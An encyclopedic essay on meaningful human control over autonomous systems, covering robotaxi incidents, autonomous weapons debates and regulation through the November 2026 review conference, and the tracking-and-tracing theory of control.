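# Meaningful human control over useful systems that their users cannot fully direct

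## Systems people use without fully directing them

Meaningful human control over a system is enough control for people to guide it by their reasons and to answer for what it does. Campaigners proposed the phrase in 2013 for autonomous weapons, and philosophers, lawyers and engineers now apply it to self-driving cars, diagnostic software and artificial intelligence (AI) in general. These systems can be useful even when nobody fully directs what they do. People disagree about how much direction, and what kind, humans must keep for their control to count as meaningful.

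### From a thermostat to an AI agent

A thermostat is the easy case. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, describes setting the one in his office to 72°F, after which it runs the heating and the air conditioning without him. He can still predict roughly what it will do, explain why it did it (the room got too cold) and turn the dial if he dislikes the result. Wood then imagines a cleverer model, which senses how warm he feels and learns to allow for his clothes and for the sun through the window. With that one he loses some of the explanation: the room cools, and he cannot readily tell why. (He also uses the thermostat as a counterexample to the theory that a controlled system must respond to people's moral reasons.)

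A passenger in a self-driving taxi chooses a destination and leaves the driving to software. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, claims that its technology drastically reduces crashes with injuries. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) includes this claim, but also reports that Waymo had taken its cars off US freeways after some drove into active construction zones, and was still working on a remedy.

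Other Waymo incidents show that passengers, and sometimes the company, may be unable to predict a car's behavior, explain it, or intervene in time. In April 2026 an empty car drove into standing water in San Antonio and was swept into a creek. According to SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026), the software slowed the cars for flooded roads but did not necessarily stop them, which few passengers could have predicted. Waymo also said that by November 2025 it had finished a software fix to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after that, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), and the federal regulator is now looking for the cause. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. During a blackout in San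 Francisco in December 2025, cars stalled at dead traffic lights because they all requested confirmation from remote staff at once, and there were too few staff to respond in time.

Suppose a user asks an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps without consulting her on each one, to handle her correspondence. It answers letters, turns down invitations and agrees to dates. She cannot list in advance the messages that will arrive, so she cannot predict the replies. If the agent is curt with an old friend, she may hear about it only weeks later, from the friend, and may be unable to find out why it happened. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) pointed out that because an agent acts out of its creator's sight, the creator may not learn of a fault until it is too late to step in. He had web crawlers and missile targeting in mind, but the point applies at least as well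 to a user whose agent handles her correspondence.

Prediction, explanation and timely intervention can each fail without the others failing. Matthias describes a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. She may know the machine thoroughly and still be too late to keep it out of a hole. A neural network may behave dependably in every test and have an off switch within reach, while nobody can read what it has stored. Such a network is opaque, meaning that people can observe its input and output but cannot follow how one leads to the other. The maker of Matthias's adaptive lift may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, yet be unable to say whether the lift will strand an executive on the 34th floor tomorrow.

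Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, list predictability, transparency and timely intervention among the things that strengthen human control. By their account, what counts as timely ranges from picoseconds to days, and another system may have to intervene where people are too slow. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, also name speed and opacity as threats to control. Another threat they name is that many organisations with different interests build and run these systems together, so each has only part of the control.

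### In, on and off the loop

Military writers classify systems by the human's role. In the usage Wood adopts, a person is in the loop if she takes a direct part in the system's decisions, and on the loop if the system runs by itself but she can override it at any time. A system is off the loop if nobody can guide or override it once it has started. The correspondence agent could fit any of these categories, depending on its settings. It might draft replies for its owner to send, send them after a delay in which she can cancel, or answer everything overnight while she sleeps.

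The stakes are highest with weapons when humans are off the loop. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where. AI can also make the weapon's behaviour harder to explain.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that being "in" the loop does not necessarily give a person more control than the other two positions. Someone whose whole job is to push a button when a light comes on is in the loop, but has neither the information nor the options to steer anything that matters. In *Magnifying human confusion* (Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, 2024), Heather Roff goes further and calls the loop an unhelpful construct. She points out that no army has ever had physical control of a weapon after its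 release, from the sling to the nuclear missile, and she locates human control in the rules and procedures armies have for using weapons.

### Trust, reliance, acceptance and acceptability

People can rely on a system they cannot fully direct without trusting it. Reliance is acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it, whatever one's attitude towards it. Trust is the expectation that the system will do the task well, and it is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability at that task. Matthias gives the example of software that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. A doctor there might trust the software very little but rely on it every day because she has nothing better.

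Acceptance of a technology means that people tolerate or use it, while its acceptability depends on whether they have good reason to. Matthias writes that society decides to use the diagnostic software on the assumption that its benefits outweigh its risks, but such an assumption can be wrong even when it is widely shared.

### Influence, control and responsibility

When a system does harm, people want to know who is responsible, and having had some effect on the outcome is not enough to make someone responsible. Matthias gives the example of a candle. If the candle burns normally and its user sets fire to the house with it, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The user lit the candle in both cases, so her causal influence was the same, but only in the first did she have the kind of control that makes someone responsible.

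Matthias takes his account of that control from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this account, a responsible person knows the particular facts surrounding her act and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. An operating manual matters morally because it specifies what a machine will do and so passes control from the maker to the operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a person can make a large and intentional difference to events and still lack such control, if she cannot respond properly to the circumstances or misjudges what the system can do.

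Moral and legal responsibility also differ. People are morally responsible when they owe others an account of what they intended and believed, or when they are fair targets of resentment, gratitude, blame or praise. Legal responsibility is whatever the law assigns, and its requirements vary. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note, strict liability and tort liability (the rules on compensation for harm) require only fairly simple causal control, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A court could therefore order a taxi company to compensate the victim of a crash for which nobody deserves moral blame.

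### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone ought to be responsible but for which no person meets the conditions of responsibility. Matthias gave the problem its name in 2004, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, worked it out for war. Put together, their argument runs like this:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and could foresee it.
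2. With an ordinary machine someone usually meets that condition: the operator while the machine works as specified, the manufacturer when it does not.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour in response to surroundings that its makers do not control, so they may be unable to predict or prevent a particular act.
4. Its users did not choose that act either, and they often cannot supervise the machine, because it acts too fast or has better information than they do.
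5. The machine is not a fit object of blame or punishment.
6. So there can be harms for which nobody is responsible.

Matthias supports the claim about makers by describing how programmers lose control of what they build. A programmer who writes a conventional program can inspect every line, so she is responsible for its errors. Someone who trains a neural network can only check it with test inputs. If the system keeps learning by trial and error after release, those tests go out of date, and the maker has to permit mistakes because the system learns by making them. He also thinks that having an expert supervise each machine would not help, since the cancer software is meant for places that have no expert.

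Sparrow asks who would be responsible if an aircraft directed by an advanced AI deliberately bombed soldiers who had laid down their weapons. The programmers may have warned the buyers that this could happen, and the more the system learns for itself, the more its programmers resemble parents whose children have left home. Sparrow accepts that a commanding officer takes responsibility for the risks of existing weapons, such as artillery shells that may land off target. But he thinks that if a machine really chooses its own targets, holding the officer responsible would blame her for choices she did not control. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved us as human suffering does. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too young to answer for what they do.

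Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so armies should not deploy such weapons. Matthias, by contrast, thinks modern societies cannot do without learning machines and must find new ways to assign moral and legal responsibility.

Neither Sparrow's nor Matthias's version of the argument shows that every learning system creates a responsibility gap. Sparrow's depends on machines far more independent than any he knew of. Matthias's depends on what a maker must foresee to be responsible. In his example, the lift company could not predict the particular half-hour wait, but it could surely predict that waits of this kind would happen. Matthias in effect dismisses such knowledge as "merely" statistical, on the grounds that it cannot guarantee against error and so does not help assign responsibility. He treats the blame a company may deserve for selling lifts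 without adequate warnings as a separate matter. That seems too quick, because the company has control over whether it sells a product with known risks.

### Where the phrase comes from

According to Roff, Richard Moyes coined the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. Moyes heads Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) objected that this promise meant very little, since a human sets the parameters of even a fully autonomous mission. A Ministry of Defence document had already called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors.

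Article 36 asked for human control over each individual attack. Operators and planners would need adequate information about the target area, why a target was suggested, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A human would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the outcome.

Many states preferred the phrase "meaningful human control" to a ban. According to Abbink and colleagues, this was because it left room for some autonomy, was easy to understand and spared diplomats from defining "autonomy". Some of the vagueness was deliberate. Roff reports that Moyes privately called the phrase a "political concept" for bringing states into talks. But the vagueness also caused problems. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, observed that people were dropping the words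 "over individual attacks", which left unclear whether humans should control the attack, the weapon or only some of the weapon's functions. A contributor to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) still finds "meaningful" too vague and proposes "mindful" instead.

UN negotiators now prefer the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which Wood treats as a new label for the same concern. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, but Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

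The phrase "meaningful human control" has spread beyond the military. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended it to self-driving cars in 2018, and Wood cites work that applies it to medicine and to AI in general. The handbook that Abbink and colleagues introduce also covers recommendation software and care robots. In the military, the phrase concerns control over "individual attacks", which medicine doesn't involve, so each new field has to decide what people should control.

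### Four views of what control takes

On one view, a person must decide each serious act or at least be able to stop it. The tracking and tracing view holds that a system is under control if its behaviour would change with the relevant human moral reasons and facts, and if its actions can be traced to at least one person in a position to understand what it can do and that they are answerable for it. Wood argues that limits set in advance give enough control, even over a system that nobody can stop once it has started. Others hold that human control is the wrong thing to demand, and that the responsibility gap does not justify demanding it.

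## The view that a person must decide or be able to stop each serious act

The people who first demanded meaningful human control held that a person must decide on each use of force as it happens, or at least be able to stop it. Article 36, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the philosopher Peter Asaro and the roboticist Noel Sharkey all argue for this. They differ over which weapons need a human decision and which need only a human who can call off the attack.

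Roff and Moyes want people to control each individual attack, as the laws of war define an attack. They distinguish attacks from higher-level strategic and operational planning, so an officer who approves a month's campaign has not, by doing so, controlled the attacks in it.

### A person can stop an error nobody foresaw

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini make the most careful case for this view. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they argue that the human controller should be a "fail-safe actor" who deals with the situations that engineered safety mechanisms cannot handle.

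Amoroso and Tamburrini start from the kinds of mistakes machines make. Researchers have tricked image-recognition systems into identifying school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles, mistakes no soldier would make. So even if an autonomous weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers on average, it could still do something disastrous where a person would have seen the problem at once. The laws of war require attackers to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians, and Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that an army can do this after removing the person who might have noticed the mistake.

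Their main example is the Harpy NG, an Israeli munition that circles an assigned area for up to nine hours, looking for enemy radar to destroy. Nobody has to do anything after launch, but in nine hours the enemy can move a mobile radar next to a school or a hospital, and what the operator knew at launch may no longer be true.

Early in the debate, the roboticist Ronald Arkin made the opposite case, suggesting that robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do because they feel no fear or anger and their makers can program them to hold fire when in doubt. But he thought that building machines with good enough perception was a daunting problem, and he did not assume anyone would solve it.

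The fail-safe argument depends on people noticing what machines miss, which is an empirical question. In its favour, a supervisor who can only abort attacks can add only one kind of error, a wrongly cancelled attack. For a strike on a suspected radar site, that error usually does less harm than hitting a school. But if the weapon is shooting down a missile aimed at a town, a wrong cancellation also kills people.

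### A person who decides can answer for it

Amoroso and Tamburrini also want the controller to be an "accountability attractor", an unfortunate term because it could also describe a scapegoat. They are concerned with criminal law. A court can convict someone of a war crime only if she had the required intent or knowledge, and when a weapon picks its own target, there may be nobody who had either.

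The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks this worry is manageable. A conscientious commander sends an autonomous weapon only where she can establish that the harm it may do is morally permissible, and if she sends it anywhere else, she is to blame. Johannes Himmelreich, also a philosopher, has defined the control such a commander would have. She controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that:

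1. if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
2. if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

The outcome can be a probability, such as a nine in ten chance of hitting the radar, so the commander need not be certain what the weapon will do.

Amoroso and Tamburrini object that a commander can claim this control only if she is confident that the battlefield resembles the one she expects. She cannot be confident of this in a crowded battle, among other machines and against an enemy trying to surprise her. If something then goes wrong, she can plead that she had no way of knowing. The manufacturer, the programmers and the officials who reviewed the weapon can each say that their part was small or that nobody could have tested for this.

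A commander who takes reckless risks on a battlefield she does not understand may well deserve moral blame, but her recklessness may not amount to the intent or knowledge that a criminal court looks for.

Some lawyers would close the gap in responsibility by making the state that deployed the weapon pay for all harm to civilians, whoever was at fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that compensation cannot replace punishment. They cite the Nuremberg Tribunal, which held that people, not abstract entities, commit international crimes, and that the law can be enforced only by punishing those individuals.

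### A decision to kill owes its victim a human judgement

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues from the rights to life and due process. Because others may override these rights only under narrow conditions, he thinks that a person must determine in each case whether those conditions hold, and that states and individuals have a duty not to delegate this judgment to a machine. Besides his argument about responsibility after a death, Sparrow makes a related argument about the killing itself. He holds that even in war we must acknowledge the people we kill as persons, and that when a machine selects them, nobody has decided that they should die.

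Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, says that letting an algorithm determine who lives crosses a moral red line. "That's not something that you can fix with better technology," she said, according to NPR's *Killer robots: U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules* (2026).

In Burri's view, a robot that follows its program shows no disrespect, just as a lion that hunts its prey is not being inconsiderate. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that she treats the decision to kill as a check on whether the target is legitimate, and leaves out the value of the life at stake. They want the controller to be a "moral agency enactor", meaning that someone capable of moral judgement makes the decision.

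Better machines would not weaken this argument, so it is the strongest basis for a permanent rule. But it is hard to reconcile with ordinary war, in which gunners shell positions without knowing who is in them and nobody considers each person killed. If a judgement about the position is enough for artillery, then a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against the same position may have made a sufficient judgement too. If it isn't enough, the argument also counts against far more than autonomous weapons.

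### Why pressing a button is not enough

Suppose an operator's screen shows a vehicle marked "hostile" and gives her eight seconds to press "fire". She cannot see the vehicle, does not know why the software marked it and has approved the last forty suggestions. She is in the loop, but her approval adds nothing to the software's output. Roff and Moyes make this one of their two premises: someone who presses a button because a computer prompts her, without awareness of what she is doing, does not have control in any substantive sense. (The other premise is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all.)

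On this view, the user needs to know what the attack is meant to achieve, how the technology works, and what is happening where it will operate. The user must start the attack while that information is still relevant, and designers should build the controls for real users rather than an ideal user in a laboratory.

In *Towards a principle for the human supervisory control of robot weapons*, Sharkey (2014) argues that a commander must be fully aware of the target area when starting a specific attack, and able to notice and react to changes. The commander also needs enough time to think about the target, its importance and the harm to others, and a quick way to call the attack off.

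Amoroso and Tamburrini add that the machine should give its reasons for suggesting a target, and that armies should train operators to know its limits. They are wary of giving an operator only a veto. As weapons get faster, the operator ends up watching decisions that are over before she can assess them. Having only a veto also worsens automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

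An army that met all these demands would lose much of the speed it bought the weapon for, and it would need a reliable radio link to every weapon in the air.

### Varying the control with the weapon and its use

Amoroso and Tamburrini do not think every weapon needs the same control. They reject the Dutch government's "wider loop", which places control in the planning of an attack, because it leaves the weapon unrestrained after launch. They also reject a ban on all autonomy, because it would outlaw defences that hardly anyone objects to, such as Israel's Iron Dome. Instead, they adapt Sharkey's five-level scale.

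| Level | Who does what | Where their proposal allows it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Everywhere |
| L3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve it before the attack | Targets that people chose during planning; attacks on people in places without civilians, such as deserts or the high seas |
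| L4 | A program selects and attacks the target while a person watches and can abort | Purely defensive systems that fire only at objects |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks the target without further human involvement | Nowhere, unless the limits of time and space are so tight that the choice of target is reliably a person's |

L1 and L2 are the default. States can agree on exceptions through if-then "bridge rules". For instance, if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in a sufficiently structured environment, a supervisor with a veto (L4) is enough. The conditions cover what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. A weapon that loiters, learns or moves in a swarm is harder to predict, which counts in favour of L1 or L2.

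The British Brimstone missile is a borderline case. In one mode, it searches a "kill box" that an operator has marked out and hits any valid target it finds there. The operator must believe that the box contains a target, or she wastes the missile. Amoroso and Tamburrini still do not make an exception for this mode, because the missile picks the target. They note that an earlier Brimstone, which had only this mode, did not comply with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and that the Royal Air Force urgently had it modified so that a person could select the target by laser. This shows that one air force found the autonomous mode unacceptable in one campaign, but not that the mode is unacceptable in general. Wood, who thinks limits set in advance can provide enough control, would view this mode more favourably.

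Like Amoroso and Tamburrini, the ICRC varies the required control, but the two proposals have different defaults. The ICRC's permits, under conditions, whatever it does not prohibit. Amoroso and Tamburrini prohibit L3 to L5 for any weapon that states have not expressly excepted. If exceptions needed consensus, one state could block every one, and military powers would have little reason to join.

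### What the legal texts require

US policy uses different words. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify when they must exercise that judgement, so judgement before launch may count as appropriate. The 2012 version let weapons select their own targets only to apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects or, under supervision, to defend bases and vehicles, and supervised weapons could not select people as targets. Senior officials could approve exceptions. Amoroso and Tamburrini thought that this policy went a long way towards meaningful human control, but that a state could change such a policy at any time.

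The UN's Group of Governmental Experts, which has discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, worked for years with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, its draft of December 2025, this phrase comes with a list of measures that states should take:

- keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
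- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning in real time;
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself.

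Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody could recall would satisfy the last measure if it destroyed itself after an hour. The draft therefore does not require a person to be able to stop each attack, and most of its measures are limits that people set beforehand.

The wording changed again in the group's final session. Greece preferred the earlier phrase but accepted "control and human judgment", according to a United Nations transcript. On the last day, Türkiye said it did not read these words as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to another United Nations transcript. States also disagree about whether existing law requires control at all. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from the 2025 talks, reports the American position that humanitarian law contains no such requirement. The British delegation agreed, but argued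 that states cannot ensure compliance with the law without human control.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closer to what campaigners want, but the Act excludes military systems. The article covers "high-risk" AI, such as software for hiring, credit or medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. In general, nobody has to approve each output, but for remote biometric identification, with some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

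None of this applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

States tried to turn the expert group's work into law at the weapons convention's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The previous conference, in 2021, had failed to open negotiations on binding rules. In *Killer Robots: Military Powers Stymie Ban*, Human Rights Watch (2021) mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for that failure. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

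This time states started from an agreed text, the report that the expert group had adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group had not settled whether an eventual instrument would be binding. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting that month, shows that states remained far apart. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, and asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It called human control important, but wanted each state to choose what form that control would take.

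WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations. On the first day Russia delayed proceedings by objecting to the agenda. The United States then suggested five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, according to NPR. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Israel, Russia and the United States as the main opponents of a binding instrument. Some delegations rejected even the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

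Under the compromise reached early on Saturday, the expert group will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and in 2028 it will recommend the instrument's legal form. Anews reports that this could be a binding protocol, but that isn't guaranteed. The ICRC, which had wanted binding rules within a year, regretted the outcome. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

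Most states want binding rules. In October, 163 states backed a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, and campaigners counted more than 95 that supported a treaty at the conference. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions, but the powers that object would probably not join.

### Whether the demand is a ban on autonomy

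Critics object that requiring this kind of control amounts to prohibiting autonomous systems. If a person must decide on each attack, the weapon is not autonomous. If she must be able to stop each attack, the weapon can never act faster than she can think or operate beyond radio contact.

The view's defenders readily accept this for some weapons. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warns that if anyone develops them, police forces might use them, and armed groups and criminals might misuse them. In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, Article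 36 calls this ban critical for protecting civilians and regrets that the expert group's draft lacks it.

The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A civilian bus becomes a military target while it carries soldiers, but may be an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon strikes. A tank does not change in this way, so a decision someone made an hour earlier is less likely to be out of date.

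This reply works well for weapons that target people, because the ban on them has its own justification. But it also implies that, for other weapons, the person watching matters less than the choice of target. If an autonomous weapon may attack a warship because warships remain military targets, then the attack is acceptable largely because people chose a suitable kind of target in advance.

Outside war, the demand is harder to apply, because someone has to decide which acts count as serious. A passenger cannot approve every braking decision a robotaxi makes, and few people would want her to. Requiring a human decision can also cause problems, as it did during the San Francisco blackout, when Waymo's cars waited for remote staff.

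## The view that control is responsiveness to human reasons: tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, judge human control over a system by whether its behaviour depends in the right way on people's reasons and whether someone is in a position to answer for it. They adapted both conditions from a theory of when an individual is responsible for her actions. On their account, nobody needs to be watching at the time. Having a person in the loop doesn't guarantee that a system responds to people's reasons. For example, a robotaxi that waits at a dead traffic light for someone to confirm its next move isn't doing what its passenger, its maker or the city wants.

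### Guidance control in one person

Philosophers disagree about whether people can be responsible for acts that have ordinary causes, such as genes and upbringing. Compatibilists think they can, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a compatibilist theory. A compatibilist can judge responsibility by the kind of process that led to the act, and part of that process may run on a computer. If responsibility came instead from a special human power to escape causation, people would seem to lose it whenever they handed a decision to a machine.

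In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a person is responsible for an act if she has guidance control over it, which means that the act comes from a mechanism that is her own and responds to reasons. A mechanism here is whatever process leads to the act, such as deliberation, habit or panic.

Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of a book first published in 1998, ask how responsive the mechanism has to be. They distinguish recognising a reason from reacting to it by choosing as it recommends. Requiring the mechanism to react correctly to every sufficient reason is too strict, because then nobody who gave in to temptation would be to blame. But requiring it to react to just some reason is too weak, since a reckless driver who would brake only for a marching band meets that standard and yet hardly responds to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza settle on "moderate"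 responsiveness, which requires a greater ability to recognise reasons than to act on them.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a woman with agoraphobia who sees someone in the street she could rescue without serious risk. She knows she ought to go out, but her phobia stops her. Powerful drugs, some brain injuries and coercive threats can excuse people in a similar way.

To apply the test, one asks what the mechanism that actually operated would have done if the reasons had been different. The person need not have had the power to bring those other circumstances about. (Matthias's version of the theory, with its free choice among alternatives, asks for more than this.)

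A mechanism is a person's own if she has taken responsibility for it. To do this, she must see, based on her evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for those effects. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility for that way of deciding, so she can't blame the coin afterwards. But someone who was brainwashed hasn't taken responsibility for how she now reasons, even if she reasons well from the beliefs others gave her.

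### From one mind to people and machines

Fischer and Ravizza considered a single mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven appeal to philosophers who think that a mind can extend beyond the brain into the tools a person uses. On this view, a commander's way of deciding what to attack may include drones, software and the staff who read its output. This larger mechanism meets the tracking condition if it responds to reasons, and the tracing condition if it is somebody's own.

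The step doesn't really depend on a theory of the mind. Someone who thinks the mind doesn't extend beyond the brain can still ask whether an attack by people and machines together would have gone differently if there had been a good reason to call it off.

### Tracking facts and reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief, and Nozick's theory is one of several that try to handle cases where that definition fails.

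Suppose a viewer is watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final, and Federer is about to win when she goes to make coffee. While she is away, rain stops play and the BBC shows last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. She comes back, sees Federer serving at match point, switches off the television and concludes that he has won. Play later resumes and he does win. Her belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but she doesn't know that Federer is this year's champion.

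Nozick explains why by adding two conditions. A person, S, knows a proposition, p, only if p is true, she believes it, and:

- if p were not true, S would not believe it (in symbols, not-p □→ S does not believe p);
- if p were true, S would believe it (p □→ S believes p).

The viewer fails the condition about p being false. If Federer had lost after the rain, she would still think that he had won.

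The arrow □→ stands for a subjunctive conditional, a claim about what would be the case. The ordinary "if ... then" of formal logic would not work here, because it makes any conditional with a false first half true. Federer did win, so "if he did not win, she does not believe that he won" would be true, and the viewer would pass. Baumann (2008) notes in *Is Knowledge Safe?* that Nozick's conditionals cover only close possibilities, not every imaginable one. They also hold fixed the method the person uses to form her belief.

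Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven put a machine in the place of the method. Suppose a soldier uses a sensor system to find out whether there are children at a target. The system tracks this fact if:

- it would not report children if there were none;
- it would report children if there were some.

A system under meaningful human control must also track reasons, meaning that its behaviour would be different if the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people were different. Suppose the figures at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives. The commander may now have a reason to attack that she lacked when she thought they were children, and the system must be able to respond to that change. A weapon that detected children perfectly but fired anyway would fail this condition because it would not respond to the reason to hold fire. A weapon designed to hold fire on children would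 also fail if it could not tell them from sandbags, because it could not apply its rule.

Their full statement of the condition requires a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware lie between the people and the effects. A system that responds well therefore does not qualify if nobody can show that it does. The system need not be infallible, and it can work with probabilities, but people have to decide how reliable it must be for each use. For example, a service robot in a hospital should respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a shop.

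### The wolf and the husky

Software can give right answers while tracking the wrong property. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example is a classifier that labels photographs as showing a wolf or a husky. It learned to detect snow, because the wolves in its training pictures had snow behind them and the huskies did not.

The claim that the wolf-and-husky classifier labelled new pictures "unfailingly" overstates its success. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe how they deliberately built a bad classifier. They chose 20 training pictures by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position and pose. They then showed people ten of its predictions, two of which were wrong,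 one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow.

Take one of the pictures it got right, a wolf in snow, and put it through the conditions:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| The animal is a wolf and the classifier answers "wolf" | Holds |
| If the animal were not a wolf, the classifier would not answer "wolf" | Fails: it would answer "wolf" for a husky in the same snow |
| If the animal were a wolf in some other setting, the classifier would still answer "wolf" | Fails: it would answer "husky" for a wolf on grass |

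A score of eight out of ten does not show what is wrong with the classifier. If every wolf in the test pictures had been in snow and no husky had, the score would have been perfect and the fault harder to find. Participants trusted the classifier much less after seeing explanations of its predictions, although the sample was small.

The example also raises the problem of how many other situations to consider. Nozick considers only close ones. In a park where the wolves live in snow all year and the huskies never see any, no close situation contains a husky in snow, so the classifier would arguably pass. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want it to pass in a great variety of settings, including snow and green vegetation. This seems right for a product that people will use in many places, but it means a system can track well in one place and badly in another.

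An automated car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists may remain under meaningful human control if the roads keep it away from them. This separation keeps the car out of the situations in which it would fail, without improving the car itself.

### Tracing an outcome to a person

A drunk driver who causes a crash may be unable to respond to reasons at the time. She is still responsible, because her responsibility traces back to her earlier choice to drink, which she made knowing that she would drive and what might happen. If someone had secretly drugged her tea, responsibility for the crash would trace back to that person instead.

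In this example a single person makes both the earlier choice and the later mistake. Autonomous systems usually involve many people, as well as machines. Van den Hoven gives the example of a pilot whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system that steers it to safety when another aircraft comes dangerously close. In a split-second emergency the pilot normally defers to the system, but she can override it, for instance if the other pilot is obviously overriding his own system.

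Van den Hoven argues that a pilot ought to check before she flies whether the cockpit will let her do what she may have to do. If she skips a check she could have made and is then locked into a course that ends in a collision, her responsibility traces back to the skipped check. No pilot can inspect everything, so she has to rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If one of them failed in a way she could not have discovered, responsibility traces back to that person instead. Designers have a duty to build the system so that its users can make such checks without undue difficulty.

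From such cases Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive the tracing condition. Among the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system, there must be at least one who:

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to her morally because of those effects and her role.

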